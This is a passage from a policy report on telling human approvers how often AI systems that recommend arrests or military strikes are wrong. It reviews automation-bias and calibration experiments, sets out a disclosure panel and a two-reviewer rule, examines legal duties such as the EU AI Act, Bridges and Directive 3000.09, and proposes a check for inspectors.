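Knowing the exact rate made no significant difference. Both groups of volunteers performed better with the good system, and their performance suffered little with the bad one. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people estimated the system's accuracy from the mistakes they noticed. Du and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their three formats had no significant effect on trust. Their students learned after every trial whether they had been right.

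This is reassuring for face matching, but many approvers cannot learn this way. The volunteers could see from the faces when the system was probably wrong, but an officer reviewing a list of suspected militants often has nothing to compare. A stated error rate could be much more useful to him than it was to the volunteers, although these experiments cannot confirm that.

### Knowing the rate and still missing the errors

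Disclosure may also fail when people know the error rate and have good evidence in front of them. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, volunteers knew that the system was right on 97.6% of pairs, and the researchers asked them to correct its mistakes. Their accuracy rose from 75% alone to 83% with the system, but they would have scored 97.6% if they had copied all its answers. Another group that also saw the system's similarity scores reached 87%, which was not significantly better.

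Volunteers failed to catch some mistakes that should have been obvious. In the last experiment, one version of the system erred only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. Even on these pairs, volunteers did worse when they saw the system's wrong answer than they had alone.

Confusion between statistics cannot explain this result, because the hit rate, the positive predictive value and the overall accuracy were all 97.6%. The three were equal because there were equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, and the system made equal numbers of mistakes on each.

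The volunteers did not have their own error rate, which would have been useful. Someone who is right about 75% of pairs has odds of 3 to 1 of being right, while the system's odds are 41 to 1. If their mistakes are independent, the system is right in about 93% of their disagreements (odds of 41 to 3). With the system that was right 54.8% of the time, the volunteer would be right in about 71% of disagreements. These figures are rough because pairs that were hard for the software also tended to be hard for people.

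An approver who knows only the system's error rate cannot make this comparison. Carragher and Hancock cite research showing that people have only moderate insight into how well they identify faces. An organisation could measure each approver's accuracy on past cases where it knows the correct answer, and give her the result along with the system's.

The volunteers were members of the public paid £2.50, and the researchers had assigned the "errors" themselves, since the real software behind the simulation had judged every pair correctly. Trained officers might do better, but their organisation would have to show that they did before relying on them to catch the system's mistakes.

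### Scores that people follow and scores that teach

A force that has calibrated its confidence scores might expect approvers to use them better. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether calibration changes what people do. In the study, 150 people said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, and 175 others said how likely they were to approve a loan after seeing a prediction that the borrower would repay it. Different groups saw different versions of the scores.

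Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Yet people trusted the calibrated scores about as much as the original ones and followed them about as closely. One reason may be that the original scores were off by only six to nine percentage points on average, which is hard to notice in 20 predictions. The result doesn't show how people would respond if a force corrected a score of 90 that really meant an 8% chance.

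Nizri and colleagues did get people to follow the scores more closely by making them more extreme. They relied on prospect theory, which holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. To compensate, they converted each calibrated probability *p* into a displayed score:

**Displayed score = *p*^(1/γ) / [*p*^(1/γ) + (1 − *p*)^(1/γ)]^(1/γ)**

They set γ, which controls the size of the distortion, to 0.71, a value from a survey of Americans. With this formula, a 15% chance appears as about 8.5% and a 90% chance as 99.8%.

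This would be a dangerous way to display alerts. An approver who saw 99.8% would expect fewer than one mistake in 500 such alerts, when the true rate was one in 10. Nizri and colleagues measured how closely actions followed the scores, not whether the decisions were good. Following a score more closely makes decisions worse when the score is wrong, for example because the system has moved to a new district.

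Another experiment had some success with scores that were too cautious. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes how 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They first practised with the correct answers, then saw predictions from a model that was about 94% accurate, and finally worked without it. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were much less certain than its accuracy justified. Another saw calibrated probabilities, most close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

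Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. Like the others, these novices had at first given too many answers near 0% and 100%, and the cautious model seems to have made them less certain in general. They did not become better than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones.

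The finding could help train overconfident approvers, but the researchers tested people only in the same session and did not examine whether they accepted bad advice. They also argue that a model's true probabilities should remain available. A police force could reasonably use cautious scores in a training exercise and explain that it had altered them. On a live alert, the approver needs the true probability, even if another number would be more persuasive or instructive.

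### Asking for a judgement before giving advice

An organisation could ask people to judge the case before they see the advice, instead of improving the advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined one such method in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI system judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

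The researchers simulated this method on ten existing datasets, containing over 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and whether offenders would be rearrested. The method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice, and did better in all ten datasets. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

However, the method beat advice only when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time in these datasets. It did 10.4 points better in those cases, but 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answers in only 47% of disagreements. People who received advice after giving a correct first answer kept that answer 80% of the time.

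These results are a reason not to use the method for alerts that are mostly false. If the same gains and losses applied to the invented system, where only 15% of alerts are right, the method would do about 8.5 points worse than advice. An alert already counts as one vote for force, so either reviewer can approve it by agreeing.

A stricter rule would keep the independent judgements but require both reviewers to agree that the person is a target. Suppose each reviewer accepts 80% of correct alerts and 10% of wrong ones, and they make their mistakes independently. The table covers 100 alerts, 15 of them correct.

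| Rule | Correct alerts approved | Wrong alerts approved | Share of approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 12 | 8.5 | 59% |
| Either of two reviewers can approve, as in the method of Berger and colleagues | 14.4 | 16.2 | 47% |
| Both reviewers must approve | 9.6 | 0.9 | 92% |

The strict rule rejects more than a third of the real targets but prevents nearly all the mistaken approvals. This is worthwhile when a wrong strike is much worse than a missed one. The rule would work less well if both reviewers relied on the same outdated file, as at Minab.

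### A disclosure panel for the invented system

Suppose auditors randomly sample 100 of the invented system's alerts from one district and find that 15 were right. After the approver records her own judgement of the case, the screen displays the panel below. The last column shows what research supports and what is a matter of judgement.

| Item | Text on the panel | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts right per 100 | About 15 of every 100 alerts like this one are right. About 85 are wrong. | Evidence that predictive values are more usable than hit rates, though Du and colleagues found no significant effect on accepting alerts. Using counts and stating the errors as well are judgements. |
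| Sample size | Auditors checked 100 alerts chosen at random. The true figure is probably between 9 and 23 in 100. | The range is a statistical calculation. Showing it to approvers is a judgement. |
| Group and place | Men aged 18 to 50 in the northern district. Auditors checked no alerts about women or about people elsewhere. | Evidence from face recognition that error rates differ between groups. The choice of groups is a judgement. |
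| Date and threshold | 3 to 14 August 2026, at a threshold of 70. The threshold has not changed since. | Calculation shows that a new threshold changes the figure. How soon an audit expires is a judgement. |
| Confidence score | Hidden, because nobody has tested what it means in this district. | Judgement. Experiments on showing scores have mixed results. |
| Unknown | How many targets the system misses. Whether the figure still holds for people who have fled their homes since August. | Judgement. |

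The main line should change with the alert. If the flagged person is a woman from the south, "15 of 100" does not apply to her, and the panel should read "No tested figure for this alert". The strongest evidence for keeping the figure beside the alert comes from the result for integrated displays in combat identification. In Von Felten and colleagues' experiment, participants' choices drifted over a long run of advice, which is a further reason to keep the figure there.

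The panel leaves out the 90% hit rate and the 95% overall accuracy, because an approver could easily mistake either for the chance that the alert is right.

A figure of 15 in 100 could do harm if approvers treated it as a quota, or if a later audit found 90 in 100 and they stopped checking, as the Israeli officers described. The panel should therefore also state that an alert is never sufficient grounds for approval, and list the independent evidence the organisation requires. To raise the chance that this person is a target from 15% to 95%, that evidence would have to be about 100 times as likely to exist for a target as for anyone else. No experiment here tested such an instruction, but without it an approver might not realise how uncertain she should still be after one supporting report.

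The organisation should test the whole panel before relying on it. It could give trained approvers a realistic mix of past alerts that it knows to be correct or wrong, show the panel to a random half of the approvers, and count separately how many correct and wrong alerts each half refuses. If the panel leads approvers to refuse more wrong alerts and no more correct ones, it has improved their judgement. If they refuse more of both, it has mainly made them more cautious, which could still be worth having before a strike but may do too much harm when police are looking for a missing child.

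## Duties to disclose and how to check that approvers were told

An organisation could choose to display such a panel, but none of the main legal rules on force-recommending systems clearly requires one. Some rules make a supplier or a police force disclose an error rate to an institution or the public rather than to the approver. Others make approvers responsible for verifying a target or understanding a weapon, but don't entitle them to the error rate they would need to do so.

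| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | Must an error rate reach the approver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | The supplier | State the system's accuracy in instructions to the organisation that uses it | Not expressly |
| Washington State's face recognition law | The public agency | Publish the rate of false matches | No, but staff must learn the system's limitations |
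| UK Equality Act, as applied in *Bridges* | The police force | Find out whether the software may be biased | No |
| Additional Protocol I | Those who plan or decide on an attack | Do everything feasible to verify the target | Not expressly |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The US military | Test weapons realistically and train the people who use them | Not as a number |

### Accuracy figures under the EU AI Act

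The European Union's AI Act puts the duty to disclose on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's official online copy of the Act, requires providers of high-risk systems to give instructions for use to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The instructions must include the expected level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. Article 15 repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics. Face recognition that identifies people without their involvement, as in police searches, counts as high-risk.

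These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even if a provider complied fully with the Act, a police force would usually still have to estimate what share of alerts will be correct, because that share depends on the force's database and on whom it searches for. Yorke points out that the Act leaves important choices about metrics to providers, so a provider could declare a hit rate and a false-positive rate, but usually not this share. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a think-tank paper on open questions about these two articles, identifies the range of techniques and uses that the Act covers as a central difficulty.

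A supplier can also raise its accuracy figure by choosing which cases to count. When Yorke kept only the parliamentary questions on which all eight versions of her software agreed, its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no answer had changed. The UK and EU provisions she examined do not specifically address this effect. A face recognition company could raise its figure similarly by dropping blurred photographs from its test, so a force should ask which cases the supplier left out.

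The instructions go to the force, which need not pass the figures on to each officer. But Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limitations and guard against automation bias, and Article 26 requires deployers to give them training, authority and support. An officer could hardly understand a system's limitations without some idea of how often it is wrong, and a court might agree. Still, a force that kept the numbers in a manual and gave officers only a general warning could claim to have complied.

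The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the Act, a company that sells targeting software only to armies does not have to give them an accuracy figure, so soldiers depend on what their government puts in the contract.

### Washington State's public reports

A 2020 law in Washington State requires public agencies, including police, to publish an accountability report before they start using face recognition. The report must include the software's rate of false matches, its possible effects on protected groups, and the agency's plan for dealing with independently measured error rates above 1%. The agency must invite public comment and update the report every two years.

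The law does not define how to calculate the rate, so an agency could divide its errors by the number of faces scanned. The Oxford Circus deployment would then have a rate far below 1%, even though nearly all of its alerts were false, and that figure would badly mislead an officer.

Agencies must also train the software's operators in its capabilities and limitations and in how to interpret its output. The training could cover the share of matches that are false, but the law doesn't expressly require that. An officer in Seattle could therefore approve a match without having seen an error rate that residents could read on a website.

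### The Bridges judgment

British police learned from a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling that they could not rely on a supplier's assurances about bias. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges challenged the force's use of live face recognition cameras. The court held that this use was unlawful, partly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

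The court also found a breach of the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force had never tried to find out, directly or through independent verification, whether its software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges thought the refusal might be understandable, but held that the force still had to meet its duty, which it could not delegate.

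The judges found that the force had not done enough to discover whether the software was biased, though they did not find that it was. The force had records of its alerts, but it had deleted the data on everyone who did not match, so nobody could compare the false alerts with the make-up of the crowd. The court also rejected the argument that human review was a sufficient safeguard, because people make mistakes too, particularly when identifying strangers.

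*Bridges* requires a force to inquire, but not to tell its officers what it finds. The Home Office's public summary of the bias in the Police National Database software gave officers no figures. The judgment supports, but does not settle, the argument that a force does not have due regard to discrimination if it relies on officers to catch biased matches and withholds the size of the bias from them.

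### Verifying a target under the laws of war

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on attacks must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one under Article 50. Article 52 has a similar rule for schools, homes and other places that normally serve civilian purposes.

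Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, which binds every state. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as revised in 2023, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

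The protocol does not mention error rates, but there is a good argument that an army that has measured its system's error rate must tell approvers. They cannot judge how much checking a name needs unless they know how reliable the list is, and passing on a number the army already has is plainly feasible. An average over a whole list cannot verify a particular target, which is what Article 57 concerns, but it shows how much doubt there is before verification begins. If only 15 of 100 alerts are right and the approver has no other evidence, the presumption of civilian status should protect the person flagged.

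The law is less clear when alerts are usually right. The protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt, and when Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a one-in-ten chance that an alert is wrong counts as substantial doubt.

There is also an incentive to leave commanders uninformed. Lawyers generally judge a commander on the information reasonably available to him at the time, so one who never heard the error rate may be legally safer than one who knew it and approved anyway. To remove that incentive, an army would have to hold the staff who run its tests responsible for passing on the results.

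### The Pentagon's rules on testing and training

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Under the directive, both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. The armed services must also train operators and commanders to understand how a system works and what its limitations are.

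Of the rules in the table, this one comes closest to requiring disclosure to the approver. But a service could meet it with a lecture on how bad weather affects sensors, without giving any error rates. The directive's first version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required an interface "readily understandable to trained operators", but an operator can easily read a score of 87 without knowing how often such a score is wrong. The Arms Control Association objects that the 2023 version leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined. It is also unclear whether the directive covers a platform such as Maven, which suggests targets for many weapons but is not itself a weapon.

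The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritizes speed. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, lists testing and certification among the areas where it wants to remove "blockers", and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the board could in principle waive parts of it, although the strategy does not mention the directive. The strategy's measures of success are speed of deployment, usage and effect on the mission. It does not require anyone to measure or disclose error rates.

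Adopting software quickly has benefits, since troops with outdated software may lose to an enemy with better software. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept that many of the barriers to adoption needed to go, but argue that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, the work of ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum did not assign this work to an office or direct any funding to it.

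The strategy also calls for the military to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Suppose a system gets a new model every two months and auditors need three weeks to check a sample of its alerts. Approvers would have no valid figure about a third of the time. Testers could shorten the gap by running each new model on past cases with known answers before troops receive it, although they would still need local alerts to measure the share of alerts that are correct. Such tests would fit the strategy's demand for feedback within days, and the Pentagon could add the results to its measures of effect on the mission.

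The Pentagon may not have enough staff to check that approvers were told. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's efforts to use AI responsibly. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Responsible AI Division whose tasks include testing and monitoring. The division had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the department's 64 planned measures were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

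GAO also surveyed officials working on 10 AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and 10 is a small sample of the 378 AI uses the department had reported. Still, without monitoring, nobody can tell a system's approvers whether last year's error rate still holds.

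The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to address the staffing shortage and to give its council on responsible AI a formal charter. Either step could make testing easier, but neither would require anyone to tell approvers a system's error rate.

Cuts to testing oversight could leave weapons' weaknesses unrecorded, so approvers could not be told about them. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office overseeing operational testing of weapons lost nearly 100 civilian posts in 2025, and that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Staff at that office told GAO that the services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid certain tests.

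### Secrecy and the difference between approvers and the public

Armed forces have a good reason not to publish everything they know about their systems' errors. If a classifier misses 40% of tanks under trees, an enemy who reads this will park tanks under trees. That reason doesn't apply to telling commanders, who already see classified images and intercepts. The error rate could appear on the same screen with the same protection.

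Each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely, but the share of alerts that are correct is one of the less useful figures for an enemy to steal. A militant who learns that 15 of 100 alerts are right still does not know how to avoid being flagged. He would learn far more from a list of the behaviours that raise a person's score.

The public needs other information, such as how many innocent people the system flags and whether the mistakes mainly affect one group. Where the government cannot publish these figures during a war, it could release them later or show them to a parliamentary committee in private. It could also disclose whether a test took place. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the senior review under Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon official replied that he could not comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights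 Watch (2023). A yes or no would have given an enemy very little useful information.

Suppliers have a separate claim to secrecy, because competitors could copy their code or training data. But testers can measure error rates without seeing either, as the National Physical Laboratory did. Washington's law requires suppliers to permit such independent tests without making them hand over proprietary data. The Pentagon's strategy requires AI contractors to expose their interfaces so that other companies can connect to them, and testers could use them too.

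A supplier might also fear that a bad result on a difficult test would lose it business to a rival that took an easy one. That is a reasonable argument for giving all suppliers the same test before publishing a comparison, but it does not justify keeping the result from an officer who is about to make an arrest.

### Refused alerts and false precision

Approvers who learn that a system is often wrong may refuse good alerts. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is right, *w* the harm from approving a wrong alert and *m* the harm from refusing a right one. Approval has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*) × *w* is less than *p* × *m*, which is the same as:

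***p* > *w* / (*w* + *m*)**

If wrongly killing someone is 19 times as bad as letting a militant escape, the approver needs to be more than 95% sure that the target is a militant. If wrongly questioning someone in the street for two minutes is a tenth as bad as letting a wanted person go, a chance of just over 9% that the person is wanted is enough. An alert with a 15% chance of being right could therefore justify the questioning but not the strike. An approver who refuses a strike at 15% has understood the figure correctly, though people will disagree about the ratios and the law also sets limits.

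The objection is stronger for very accurate systems, where most refusals could be mistakes. People in the London face-matching experiment overruled a program they knew to be reliable, so disclosure does not eliminate excessive caution. But secrecy can also make people cautious. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model if nobody has worked out where it fails, and then work around it. They offer no experimental evidence, but the claim is plausible. An operator who knows that a system fails mostly in towns can keep using it in open country, while one who has seen a few unexplained failures may stop using it altogether.

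Critics could also object that wartime figures look more exact than they are. A range that allows for small samples and unresolved alerts solves this, and even a rough range is useful. If the range is 60% to 75%, a commander who needs to be 95% sure should get more evidence wherever in that range the true figure lies.

A range is no help if the checkers used too broad a definition of a target, as they may have done for Lavender. The army should then withdraw the result and show on the screen that there is no tested figure. If the screen showed nothing, approvers would still form an estimate, perhaps from the confidence score or from the fact that their superiors had bought the system.

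### A check for inspectors

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to control military AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An inspector could at least find out whether approvers know how often their system is wrong. This report proposes the following check, which is not an existing legal standard.

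| Question | What the inspector does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a local figure? | Asks for a random, blind audit of alerts from the place where the approvers work | The only figures come from the supplier or another district |
| How old is it? | Compares the audit's date with the latest change to the software, threshold, database or population | Something important changed after the audit |
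| Does the screen show it? | Watches approvers handle alerts | The figure is only in a manual or a training course |
| Can approvers say how many of 100 such alerts are wrong? | Asks each of them privately, away from the screen | Many answers are outside the audit's range |
| Do refusals rise when the figure worsens? | Compares refusal rates between periods or districts with different figures | Refusals stay level or fall |

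Wrong answers to the fourth question can show what went wrong in training. For the invented system, the correct answer is about 85. An approver who answers 10 has probably mistaken the 90% hit rate for the share of alerts that are correct. One who answers 5 may be thinking of the false-positive rate or the 95% overall accuracy. If the alert on her screen scored 87 and she answers 13, she is reading the score as a probability.

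For the fifth question, suppose 10% of alerts are wrong in one district and 40% in another, and approvers in both refuse half of the wrong alerts and 5% of the right ones. They will refuse 9.5% of all alerts in the first district and 23% in the second. With 200 alerts from each district, the inspector would expect 19 refusals in the first and 46 in the second, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If approvers in the second district also refuse only 9.5% of all alerts, and still refuse 5% of the right ones, they are stopping only about one wrong alert in six.

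A rise in refusals would not prove that approvers had used the figure, because the extra mistakes might have been easy to spot. To test whether approvers use the figure, the inspector could adapt the randomised trial suggested for the disclosure panel, telling one group that 10 in 100 such alerts are wrong and the other that 40 are. If both groups refuse equally often, the figure probably has little effect on their decisions. He should tell everyone afterwards which figure was true.

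He should also record how long approvers spend on each alert when the figure improves, in case they stop checking, as the Israeli officers reportedly did.

For a military system, an inspector with security clearance could publish the answers to the five questions without publishing the error rate. Citizens would then learn whether their commanders had a current error rate and understood it, and an enemy would learn almost nothing about how to deceive the system.
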